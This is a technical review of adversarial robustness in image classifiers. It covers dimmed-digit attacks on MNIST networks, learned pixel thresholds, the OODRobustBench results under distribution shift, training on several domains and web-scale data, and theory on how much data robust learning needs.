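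Attack success rises with divergence, but the evidence is weak because there are only three datasets, each with a different $\varepsilon$, and the average distance ranks MNIST and Fashion-MNIST in the opposite order from divergence. If the training and test images are random draws from one source, the true divergence is zero, and the estimates reflect the limited samples and the projection.

The datasets also differ in ways unrelated to coverage. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, while CIFAR-10 has many intermediate values. Ding, Lui and colleagues pushed CIFAR-10's pixel values towards the extremes and trained new networks on the altered images (*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, 2019). Robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 78.1%, although the number of images was the same and networks trained in the ordinary way were slightly less accurate than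 before.

### Dimming the digits

For their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues made new test images by changing every pixel in the same way:

$$x'=\alpha x+\beta .$$

Pixels range from −0.5 (black) to 0.5 (white). An $\alpha$ below 1 reduces contrast, and a positive $\beta$ brightens the whole image. With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\beta=0$, white strokes fall to 85% of full brightness and the black background rises to 15%. Setting $\beta=0.15$ brings the strokes back to full white and makes the background 30% grey, so the digit looks faded only because its background is lighter. These images are easy to read, and the network still classifies them correctly. The attack then starts from the dimmed image.

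A change of 0.3 is larger relative to a faded digit than to one with full contrast. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a stricter test, in which the attack may move each pixel by less than $\alpha\varepsilon$. To see why this is a fair comparison, take any change $\delta$ to the original image and shrink it to $\alpha\delta$. Then

$$x'+\alpha\delta=\alpha(x+\delta)+\beta,$$

which is the dimmed version of the attacked original. If a classifier ignored brightness and contrast, dimming would make it hardly any easier to fool under the stricter limit. The match isn't exact, because an attack can darken a grey background but not a black one. This extra freedom probably matters little. When Ding and colleagues let attacks on their own MNIST network go outside the valid pixel range, its robust accuracy stayed at 95.1%.

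The table gives the MNIST results, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the brightest an attack can make a background pixel, which is the background's brightness plus the stricter limit.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Background | Accuracy | Success, limit 0.3 | Success, limit $0.3\alpha$ | Brightest attacked background, limit $0.3\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% | 0.30 |
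| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% | 0.51 |

Accuracy changes by at most 0.3 points, so a developer who tested the network on dimmed digits without attacking it would not notice a problem. But in the last row, almost every attack succeeds, even under the stricter limit.

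Other networks failed in a similar way. With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.05$, attack success on an adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST network rose from 6.4% to 62.6%, or to 56.0% under the stricter limit. Zhang and colleagues also tested an MNIST network by Wong and Kolter, whose training method makes it possible to prove that no allowed change to a given training image will fool the network. The same dimming raised attack success from 2.2% to 86.4%, or to 80.7% under the stricter limit. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of a particular image, and the dimmed test images lie outside these neighbourhoods.

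### Missing data or fixed thresholds?

Zhang and colleagues define a blind-spot image as one that people and the network classify correctly but that lies far from every training image. The dimmed digits don't clearly meet this definition, because at $\alpha=0.7$ and $\beta=0$ their distribution of $D$ was almost the same as that of the original test images. Zhang and colleagues take this as a warning that distance can't reliably detect such images. The dimming experiment also doesn't support their first finding, since attack success rose sharply although $D$ barely changed.

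The network's first layer suggests a more specific cause. Mądry and colleagues had inspected the same network and found that it used only three of its 32 first-layer filters. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it computed

$$\max(0,\,ax-b)$$

for each pixel $x$, with constants $a$ and $b$. The output is zero for every pixel darker than $b/a$. When the background is black and an attack can add at most 0.3, a threshold slightly above 0.3 removes anything the attack does to the background. Nobody programmed these thresholds, which came from adversarial training alone.

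A lowest threshold just above 0.3 would explain both the steady accuracy and the successful attacks. The first layer would still erase a 30% grey background, so the network would classify the digit as before, but an attack would have to brighten a background pixel only slightly to get it past the threshold. The results in the table fit this explanation, because success under the stricter limit rises with every step in the last column. The attack success rates under the limit of 0.3 follow the same order when 0.3 is added to the background's brightness, as do those for Wong and Kolter's MNIST network with its limit of 0.1. Fading of the strokes can't be the main cause, because with $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.05$ the strokes stay fully white, yet success under the stricter limit is 82.5%, compared with 15.2% when the strokes fade and the background is darker.

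The last column also gives the furthest any pixel can end up from its value in the undimmed image. In the third row, for example, dimming moves a background pixel by 0.10 and the attack can add 0.24, for a total of 0.34. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network on undimmed digits and found that the median change needed to fool it was also 0.34. Zhang and colleagues' success rate in that row is 52.3%, close to the 50% that this median implies. Dimming therefore seems to work much like a larger $\varepsilon$, because it uses up part of the range that training had protected. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack goes beyond the threat model used in training.

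Thresholds may not account for all of the network's robustness. When Mądry and colleagues built thresholds and other features they had observed into a network by hand, a simple attack fooled it on every test image. Schott and colleagues had more success by rounding every pixel to black or white before passing the image to an ordinary network. The median change needed to fool this network was again 0.34, though its accuracy under changes of up to 0.3 was only 64%, against 88% for Mądry and colleagues' network. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes threshold filters in other robust MNIST networks but reports no consistent relation between their number and robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov, 2022) reports many such filters in the first layer of later robust networks.

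Brightness changes can also cause failures without an adversary. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) tested networks on digits altered in 15 ways. On brightened digits, an ordinary network was 97.3% accurate, while two adversarially trained networks scored 44.6% and 10.4%, the second no better than guessing. Mu and Gilmer suggest learned thresholds as a likely reason. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also reports severe drops for adversarially trained networks on this benchmark.

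Training data still matters under the threshold account. Ding and colleagues trained new networks on digits that they had dimmed by the same formula with $\beta=0$. For $\alpha$ between 0.93 and 0.97, about 95% of predictions withstood attacks of up to 0.3, as on undimmed digits. When they first rounded the pixels to black or white, the figure was about 98.5% even at $\alpha=0.79$. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 94.85% of attacks with the same limit succeeded at $\alpha=0.8$. The rounding makes the comparison imperfect, but dimmed digits evidently aren't hard to defend if the training set contains them.

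Missing data and fixed thresholds are parts of the same explanation. Because every training image had a black background, a threshold slightly above 0.3 was good enough, and nothing in training favoured a rule that adjusts to the background. The distance $D$ could easily miss this gap, since a network that erases dark greys in its first layer computes nearly the same embedding for a digit on black as for one on dark grey, even though the raw pixels clearly differ.

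Filling these gaps requires knowing what they are. When Mu and Gilmer trained their ordinary network further on any one of their alterations, its accuracy on that alteration rose to about 99%. Training on all but one of 31 alterations raised average accuracy on the omitted one from 90.4% to only 91.7%. Training on data that match the test images isn't always enough, either. Ding and colleagues blurred the digits so that more pixels had intermediate values, then trained and tested on images with the same blur. Robust accuracy still fell from 95.1% to 83.1% at the strongest blur, although ordinary training gave 99.0% accuracy.

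### Rare images and low-density regions

Work on rare images gives better support for Zhang and colleagues' first finding, that isolated images are easier to attack. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They called a training image atypical if networks were much less likely to label it correctly when it was left out of training. About 40% of the images were atypical. They then selected the test images whose classification depended strongly on one of these atypical images. Such pairs usually look alike, so each of these test images had at least one close counterpart in the training set.

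During adversarial training, accuracy on these test images rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed near 10%, even when the network had learned to resist attacks on almost all of the atypical training images. One similar example can be enough for the network to label an image correctly but not enough for it to resist attacks on that image. A coverage figure with $k=1$ could therefore suggest good accuracy but provide little information about robustness.

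Including all the atypical images also reduced a network's accuracy on typical test images from 92% to 85%, and its robust accuracy on them from 52% to 44%. Xu and colleagues suggest that some atypical images, such as a plate that looks like an apple, resemble another class and make the two classes harder to distinguish.

Adversaries can aim for sparse regions of the data. Xiong and colleagues describe an attack by Zhu and others that changes an image to raise the loss and move it towards less dense data. The resulting images are more likely to fool other networks trained on the same dataset, which helps an adversary who can't inspect the target. As a defence, Song and others used a model of the training data to move unusual inputs back towards denser regions before classifying them. Schott and colleagues list this among the defences that have not proved effective, partly because many adversarial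 examples still look like normal data.

A defender might instead reject inputs whose embeddings are far from the training data. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests this on images that an attack has altered heavily without changing the label the network assigns. A nearest-neighbour detector never flagged them. A detector using a different distance between embeddings caught them until the attack was changed to keep their embeddings close to those of normal images. The modified attack escaped detection every time, even without access to the detector's parameters.

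Zhang and colleagues also claim that blind spots are "almost inevitable" in high-dimensional data, because no practical training set can cover every possibility. They estimate that about half of CIFAR-10's test images are already in blind spots, but they give no cutoff distance, so the estimate seems to rest on how many attacks succeed. High dimension alone probably doesn't determine how robust a classifier is. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Shafahi and others in which classifiers trained on MNIST images enlarged to CIFAR-10's dimension were still more robust than CIFAR-10 classifiers. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable depend on assumptions about how the data is spread, and that such examples can in principle be avoided if each class occupies a small enough region.

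## 706 robust models tested under distribution shift

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 image classifiers, nearly all of them adversarially trained. They wanted to find out how robust the classifiers remain under a wider range of changes than dimming the images in one simple dataset. Leaderboards such as RobustBench had measured robustness only in-distribution, by attacking images from the same source as the training data.

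### How the benchmark works

For 396 CIFAR-10 models, the threat model uses an ℓ∞ limit, which allows each pixel to change by at most 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another 239 CIFAR-10 models use an ℓ2 limit, which restricts the combined size of all the pixel changes (the square root of the sum of their squares). The 56 ImageNet models use an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, and the remaining 15 models were designed to resist other attacks or image corruptions. Li and colleagues took 187 models from published work and trained the rest themselves.

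Each model is tested under 19 data shifts. Fifteen are corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The other four are natural shifts. For ImageNet these are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard networks had misclassified. For CIFAR-10 they are the replications CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10's size (CINIC), and shrunken renditions from ImageNet-R (CIFAR10-R). Counting both datasets' natural shifts, there are 23 in total. The attack perturbs the shifted image within the same limit as in training.

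Let $R_i$ be the robust accuracy on natural dataset $i$, and $R_{j,s}$ the robust accuracy under corruption $j$ at strength $s$. The score for data shifts is

$$R_{\text{data}}=\frac12\left(\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}R_i+\frac1{75}\sum_{j=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5}R_{j,s}\right).$$

Each natural dataset therefore counts for an eighth of the score and each corruption for a thirtieth, so CIFAR10-R has almost four times the weight of fog.

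The benchmark also includes six unforeseen attacks, which alter the original test images in ways outside the threat model used in training. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, one attack raises the limit to 12/255 and another uses an ℓ2 limit instead. PPGD and LPA limit the change as measured by LPIPS, a distance that approximates how different two images look to people. StAdv shifts pixels slightly, and ReColor alters the colours. The score is the mean over the six attacks.

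Testing one model on all the data shifts takes 80 rounds of attacks, including one on the original test set. Li and colleagues therefore used MM5, an attack about 32 times faster than the standard one, AutoAttack. On the original test images, robust accuracies measured with the two attacks differed by 0.16 points on average.

### The top CIFAR-10 model

The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model with the highest in-distribution robust accuracy is a large convolutional network trained with synthetic images. It scores 70.7% on the original test set, 44.4% under data shifts and 35.8% under unforeseen attacks.

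About half of the 26-point fall in robust accuracy under data shifts comes from ordinary mistakes. The model's accuracy without any attack drops from 93.2% to 76.0%, and an image that it already mislabels can't count towards robust accuracy. The other half comes from greater vulnerability among the images that the model still labels correctly, as the share of these that withstand the attack falls from 76% to 58%. If that share had stayed the same, robust accuracy under data shifts would have been 57.7%. The greater vulnerability fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that attacks succeed more often on images far from the training data.

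### Why the most robust models lose most

The average CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model loses 18 points under data shifts, compared with 26 for the top model. One of the weakest published models falls from 43.3% to 25.3%, also a loss of 18 points. The figures that Li and colleagues report imply this relation between ID and OOD robust accuracy, in percent:

$$\text{OOD}\approx 0.71\times\text{ID}-5.$$

The loss is then $0.29\times\text{ID}+5$, which grows with ID robust accuracy. Each point gained on the original test set adds only about 0.7 points on the shifted ones. This return is constant because the relationship is linear, although Li and colleagues call it diminishing returns. The top model also keeps a larger share of its robust accuracy than the weak one, 63% against 58%.

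For most data shifts, a linear fit on ID robust accuracy explains over 90% of the variation between models in OOD robust accuracy ($R^2>0.9$). The known linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy didn't guarantee this, because accuracy and robustness often trade off. On CIFAR-10, ordinary ID accuracy showed no clear relation to OOD robust accuracy, so a developer can't use it as a substitute for ID robust accuracy.

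The relation is much weaker for CIFAR10-R, ImageNet-A, noise, fog and contrast. For many of these shifts it weakens further when the less accurate and less robust models are left out, which suggests that the exceptions are mostly strong models. One published model with an in-distribution robust accuracy of 60.9% lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Its overall rank fell from 22nd in-distribution to 57th out-of-distribution. Three other models trained by the same method didn't have this problem, but all the models trained with AutoAugment, a popular augmentation scheme, did. Developers choosing among the best models therefore have the most reason to test them on the shift itself.

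### What the ceilings assume

Li and colleagues extended each line to an ID robust accuracy of 100% to predict the best OOD result that current methods could reach.

| Models | Average loss, data shifts (points) | Average loss, unforeseen attacks (points) | Ceiling, data shifts | Ceiling, unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 42 | 71% | 35% |
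| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 | 43% | 52% |

For ImageNet under data shifts, the line relating robust accuracy under shift to in-distribution (ID) robust accuracy is roughly $0.49\times\text{ID}-6$. The ceilings for individual shifts range from almost zero to 100%. For fog on ImageNet, the slope is only about 0.1, so a gain of ten points in ID robust accuracy corresponds to about one more point in fog.

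These ceilings are forecasts, and a model might exceed them. They assume that future training methods will resemble those already tested, and that the line continues well past the best existing models, which reach 71% ID robustness on CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ and 60% on ImageNet. Perfect ID robustness may not be possible. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that current methods would level off near 90% on CIFAR-10. They estimate a similar limit for people, because the attack changes about one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fits. At 90% ID robustness, the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ line predicts 59% robustness under data shifts.

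The choice of scale matters even more. Li and colleagues fitted their lines to untransformed accuracies, but Recht and colleagues' model of skill and difficulty gives a straight line only after both accuracies are transformed by $\Phi^{-1}$. On that scale, perfect ID robustness implies perfect OOD robustness, so there is no ceiling below 100%. If a line on the transformed scale matches Li and colleagues' line at ID robust accuracies of 43% and 71%, the two differ by less than one percentage point between those values. At 90%, the transformed line predicts an OOD robust accuracy of 67% instead of 59%. It is hard to tell from existing models which line is right, and therefore whether OOD robustness has a ceiling below 100%.

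### Unforeseen attacks as a gap in coverage

Adversarial training uses only changes within the allowed set $S$, so a threat model can have gaps in coverage just as a dataset can. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an ID robust accuracy of 49.4%. Its accuracy averaged 45.5% against the two unforeseen attacks with ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limits, but only 19.1% against the other four. The mean across all six, 27.9%, hides this difference.

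Robustness to the training attack also predicts robustness to similar attacks much better than to dissimilar ones. $R^2$ is above 0.7 when the test attack only changes the size of the perturbation limit or switches between ℓ∞ and ℓ2. On CIFAR-10, it is close to zero for ℓ∞ models attacked with LPA or StAdv, so progress on the usual leaderboard barely predicts robustness to those attacks. Robustness to ReColor, another dissimilar attack, does correlate well with robustness to the training attack.

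A strong correlation doesn't mean a model is safe. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that networks trained at one limit on the size of input changes do poorly at other limits. Training with small changes doesn't protect against large ones, while training with large changes lowers both ordinary accuracy and robustness to small changes.

Developers can add more attacks to training, but then those attacks are no longer unforeseen. Some of the best results against the four dissimilar attacks come from networks trained on changes with an LPIPS limit, the same kind of limit that PPGD and LPA use. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) instead proposes updating a model as new types of attack appear, because no initial list of threats will be complete. The defender still has to know about an attack before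 training against it.

### What raises adversarial effective robustness

Li and colleagues adapted Taori and colleagues' effective robustness, replacing accuracy with robust accuracy, to identify techniques that help beyond raising ID robustness. The resulting measure, adversarial effective robustness (AER), is the number of points by which a model's OOD robust accuracy exceeds what the fitted line predicts from its ID robust accuracy. A model below the line has a negative AER.

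The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ threat model. The first three rows compare the same architecture with and without additional data. The last five use different architectures and training settings, so differences between them don't isolate the effect of the method.

| Model | ID robust accuracy | Data shifts | AER, data shifts | Unforeseen attacks | AER, unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
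| No extra data | 57.2% | 35.9% | 0.3 | 29.4% | −2.2 |
| Synthetic extra data | 66.2% | 42.8% | 0.7 | 33.7% | −2.1 |
| Real extra data | 66.0% | 42.6% | 0.7 | 34.0% | −1.7 |
| Standard adversarial training | 52.4% | 31.6% | −0.6 | 26.5% | −2.8 |
| Variation regularisation | 49.9% | 31.8% | 1.5 | 34.7% | 6.6 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.8% | 32.5% | −0.7 | 46.2% | 16.2 |
| Margin maximisation (MMA) | 41.9% | 24.7% | 0.0 | 35.1% | 10.7 |
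| Adaptive smoothing | 69.5% | 43.3% | −1.0 | 46.7% | 9.4 |

Extra data raised robust accuracy under data shifts by about 7 points, but AER by only 0.4. Nearly all the benefit was what the line predicts from higher ID robustness. (How much robustness additional data can buy within one distribution is a separate question.)

Architecture had a somewhat larger effect. On ImageNet, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, had an AER of 1.5 under data shifts, while ResNet-152, a convolutional network with similar ID robustness, had an AER of −1.3. But ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, had higher robust accuracy than the transformer under those shifts (21.7% against 18.0%) because its ID robustness was higher. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) later compared 1,440 ways of adapting pretrained networks to six datasets with adversarial training. Convolutional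 networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best on a mix of original images, corruptions and attacks, most of them unseen in training.

The large gains in AER came from particular training methods and were confined to unforeseen attacks. Variation regularisation penalises a network when allowed changes to an image alter the network's internal features too much. Hypersphere embedding rescales features and weights to a fixed length. MMA tries to enlarge the smallest change that would fool the network on each image, and adaptive smoothing combines a robust network with a more accurate one. Li and colleagues don't explain why these methods help. They report checking MM5 against AutoAttack but report no similar check for attacks such as LPA and StAdv, so some of the gain could be due to those attacks being weak. For data shifts, no method in the table is more than 1.5 points above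 the line.

### Tolerating shift without resisting attacks

High accuracy under natural shifts doesn't imply any resistance to attacks. CARD-Deck, a collection of compressed networks, held first place on RobustBench's leaderboard for corrupted images. In Li and colleagues' tests, it was 83.5% accurate under data shifts, 7.5 points better than the top adversarially trained model, but its robust accuracy was 1.0% on the original test set, 0.5% under data shifts and zero against the unforeseen attacks. Corruptions such as fog and noise don't target a particular classifier's weaknesses as attacks do, so average accuracy over many corruptions can be high even if some small change to almost any image would cause the classifier to mislabel it.

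Adversarial training can also make a classifier less accurate under natural shifts. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies a simple case with one feature that always matches the label and a spurious one that matches it only in most training examples. If the spurious feature is easier to learn, adversarial perturbations can make the classifier rely on it more. When the spurious correlation is moderate, however, ℓ∞ perturbations often reduce this reliance. The analysis covers linear classifiers on artificial data, so it shows that both effects are possible but not which is more common in real networks.

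### Training on several domains

Each model in *OODRobustBench* was trained on one main source of images. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) instead trained models on several domains at once, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested them on one left out of training, for example sketches. They concluded that robustness carries over to unseen domains. The table gives their results for adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255.

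| Dataset | Robust accuracy, training domains | Robust accuracy, unseen domain | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 76.0% | 56.7% | 75% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in several styles) | 52.3% | 34.0% | 65% |
| VLCS (photographs from several collections) | 58.8% | 47.1% | 80% |
| CAMELYON17 (tissue images from several hospitals) | 83.3% | 61.0% | 73% |
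| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras in several places) | 52.9% | 4.0% | 7% |

Apart from TerraIncognita, the losses are between 12 and 22 points, similar to the average of 18 that Li and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, though the attack limit here is only a quarter as large. The two studies' conclusions differ more than their numbers. Alhamoud and colleagues don't compare these models with ones trained on a single domain, so their results can't show how much the additional domains helped.

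Adversarial training failed most clearly on TerraIncognita, where it reduced accuracy on unattacked images from the unseen location from 44.1% to 27.5%, and few of the remaining correct answers stayed correct under attack. Accuracy on unattacked images fell much less at the unseen hospital, from 93.6% to 91.4%.

Visual similarity between domains didn't predict how well robustness carried over. Alhamoud and colleagues measured similarity with FID, which compares the distributions of two sets of image embeddings. They measured robustness by how much an image could change, on average, with the label provably staying the same. Photographs were the domain least similar to the others by FID, yet a classifier trained on the other three domains had greater provable robustness on photographs than on its own training domains. A coverage figure based on similar embeddings could mislead in the same way.

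A developer who has unlabelled images from the deployment distribution can use them in training. In *TAROT*, Yang, Lee and Kim (2025) prove that robust error on a target domain is at most the sum of three terms: a stricter version of ordinary error on the source domain, a measure of how differently classifiers behave on the two domains when only the target is attacked, and the error of the best single classifier for both. Their method tries to reduce the first two terms, using the model's own predictions as provisional labels for the target images. They report better robustness than earlier methods, both on the target and on domains that contributed no training images.

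### Adversarial training on web-scale data

The best evidence that a model can beat the ImageNet ceiling comes from ΔCLIP. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained it adversarially from the start on a large web collection of captioned images. With an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, its robust accuracy was 60.0% on ImageNet and, on the four natural shifts, 49.4% on ImageNetV2, 21.6% on ImageNet-A, 81.5% on ImageNet-R and 42.9% on ObjectNet. The average over the four shifts is 48.9%, above the predicted ceiling of 43%.

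That ceiling also includes corruptions, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. ΔCLIP would need to score about 37% on corrupted images to exceed the ceiling, but it is almost certainly above the line. The best ImageNet model in *OODRobustBench* had nearly the same ID robust accuracy, 59.8%, and scored 23.6% under data shifts. ΔCLIP would score 24.4% even if it got every corrupted image wrong. The comparison isn't exact, because Wang and colleagues used a different attack and only 1,000 images from each dataset.

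Broader training data is a plausible reason for the improvement. Two earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE, started from OpenAI's CLIP but used only ImageNet for adversarial training. The more robust of the resulting models had a robust accuracy of 42.5% on ImageNet and averaged 22% on the same four natural shifts, so it kept about half of its robust accuracy, while ΔCLIP kept four fifths. Both models were trained on varied web images at some stage, so the variety may matter most during adversarial training. However, ΔCLIP is also a larger network with far more adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

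The standard corruptions may barely be a distribution shift for ΔCLIP, just as sketches may barely be one for CLIP. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that large web collections already contain blur, compression artefacts and most of the other standard corruptions. A high score on these corruptions would therefore be weak evidence of how well the model handles inputs that the collection lacks. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, ΔCLIP's accuracy was 37.8% without an attack and 5.0% with one.

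## How much robustness more training data buys on CIFAR-10

In 2018, the most robust published CIFAR-10 network, which was adversarially trained, resisted attacks on nearly all of its training images but on only 47% of test images. Without attacks, it labelled about 87% of test images correctly. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues suggested in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images may be too few. The training and test images come from the same distribution, so the question is how far additional images from that distribution can improve robustness.

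### Two overlapping classes

Schmidt and colleagues study a case simple enough to solve. There are two equally common classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and each input is a list of $d$ numbers,

$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma z .$$

Here $\theta$ is the average input of the positive class, $z$ is standard normal noise, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The entries of $\theta$ are typically about 1 in size. A learner can estimate $\theta$ with $w$, the average of $y_ix_i$ over $n$ training examples. The classifier then predicts the sign of the dot product $w\cdot x$.

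If an adversary may change each entry by up to $\varepsilon$, the best attack moves every entry against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With $\lVert w\rVert_2$ for the length of $w$, the two accuracies are

$$\text{ordinary}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2}\right),\qquad \text{robust}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2}\right).$$

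When $w$ is learned from few examples, it is mostly noise. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, because the noise in $w$ is unrelated to the noise in $x$ and their products largely cancel when summed over many entries. But an adversary can align every change to $x$ with $w$, including its noise, so the effects of the changes add up.

Suppose $d$ is a million, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, $\sigma=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$. With one training example, $w\cdot\theta$ is about 1 million and $\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2$ is about 400,000, so ordinary accuracy is $\Phi(2.5)$, or 99.4%. But $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is about 16 million, so the attack subtracts about 4 million from the score and robust accuracy is practically zero. Robust accuracy is still only 1.5% with ten examples, but it reaches 82% with twenty and 99.9% with thirty.

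Schmidt and colleagues prove that the gap grows with dimension. If $\sigma$ is at most a certain constant times $d^{1/4}$, one example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy, while a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is enough for 99% robust accuracy. No learning method can do much better, because with fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every method has a robust error close to one half. A hundredfold increase in dimension therefore raises the number of examples needed for robust accuracy roughly tenfold.

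The proof of the lower limit uses the best estimate of $\theta$ that the examples allow. If all its entries are smaller than $\varepsilon$, the adversary can subtract the estimate from every positive input and add it to every negative one. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has only those examples. This attack uses one fixed change per class, so a distribution shift of the same form would do as much damage without an adversary.

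The lower limit is weak at moderate sizes. For the numbers above, with $\theta$ drawn at random, it implies a robust error of at least 29% after one training example, but this minimum falls to almost zero after two. The proof shows how the number of examples required grows, but not how many are needed for a real dataset.

The requirement also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every entry is 1 or −1, like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Rounding each entry to 1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough for robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues found that networks with built-in thresholds needed far fewer MNIST images to become robust, but thresholds made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

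### Unlabelled examples

The thirty examples in the worked case don't all need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) use self-training, in which an ordinary classifier learns from the labelled examples and labels the rest, and a robust classifier then learns from all of them. In the worked case, the classifier built from one example would label further inputs with 99.4% accuracy. Even if it mislabelled one input in thirty, averaging the inputs using those labels would give a robust accuracy of about 99%.

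Carmon and colleagues prove that this works in general for the Gaussian model. The number of labels that gives reasonable ordinary accuracy is also enough for high robust accuracy, and only the number of unlabelled inputs has to grow. But if half of those inputs belong to neither class, the method needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many in total.

The researchers then tried self-training on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 more pictures from Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They used a classifier to pick out pictures that seemed to belong to CIFAR-10's ten classes, and excluded any that were close to a test image. Robust accuracy was 62.5%, against 55.4% for the best earlier method without the extra pictures, and ordinary accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Using 100,000 pictures gave about half the gain. A network trained on all 500,000 in the ordinary way was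 96.4% accurate but had a robust accuracy of zero, so the extra pictures alone gave no protection.

The house-number dataset SVHN has about 531,000 additional labelled images, which allowed a direct test of how much labels matter. Adding these images with machine-assigned labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, compared with 86.4% using the true labels, so almost all the benefit came from the images themselves.

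### The cost in ordinary accuracy

More data can also widen the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers on unattacked inputs. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves this for Gaussian classes, using a simplified loss, $-y\,(w\cdot x)$, and a limit on the size of each weight. Ordinary training gives every feature the largest allowed weight, with the sign of the feature's average in the training data. Adversarial training does the same when that average is larger than $\varepsilon$. When the average is smaller, the attack could cancel the feature, so adversarial training gives it zero weight.

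Let $\mu$ be the feature's true average. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\mu$, more data helps the ordinary classifier find the right sign and makes the robust one more likely to drop the feature, so the difference in loss keeps growing. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\mu$, the difference grows at first and eventually shrinks. With $\mu=1$, noise of standard deviation 2 and $\varepsilon=0.9$, the difference grows until at least the eighteenth example.

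This result is compatible with the earlier ones, because Schmidt and Carmon measure performance under attack, while Chen and colleagues measure loss without an attack. Loss is also different from accuracy. On CIFAR-10, extra data has so far reduced the drop in ordinary accuracy that comes with adversarial training. WideResNet-70-16, a large network architecture, had an ordinary accuracy of 85.3% after adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone and 93.3% after training with 50 million additional images.

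Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unattacked images. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% on these images, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. For the 96 CIFAR-10 models trained with an ℓ∞ limit that Bunzel could match to an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture, the average difference was 7.6 points.

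### AutoAttack and the current record

Comparing robust accuracies across studies requires a common attack. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers can't make their defence look better by tuning the attack badly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest input that the network labels differently, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if none of the four succeeds. Under AutoAttack, Carmon and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 59.5%, three points lower than they had measured, and Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 44.0%.

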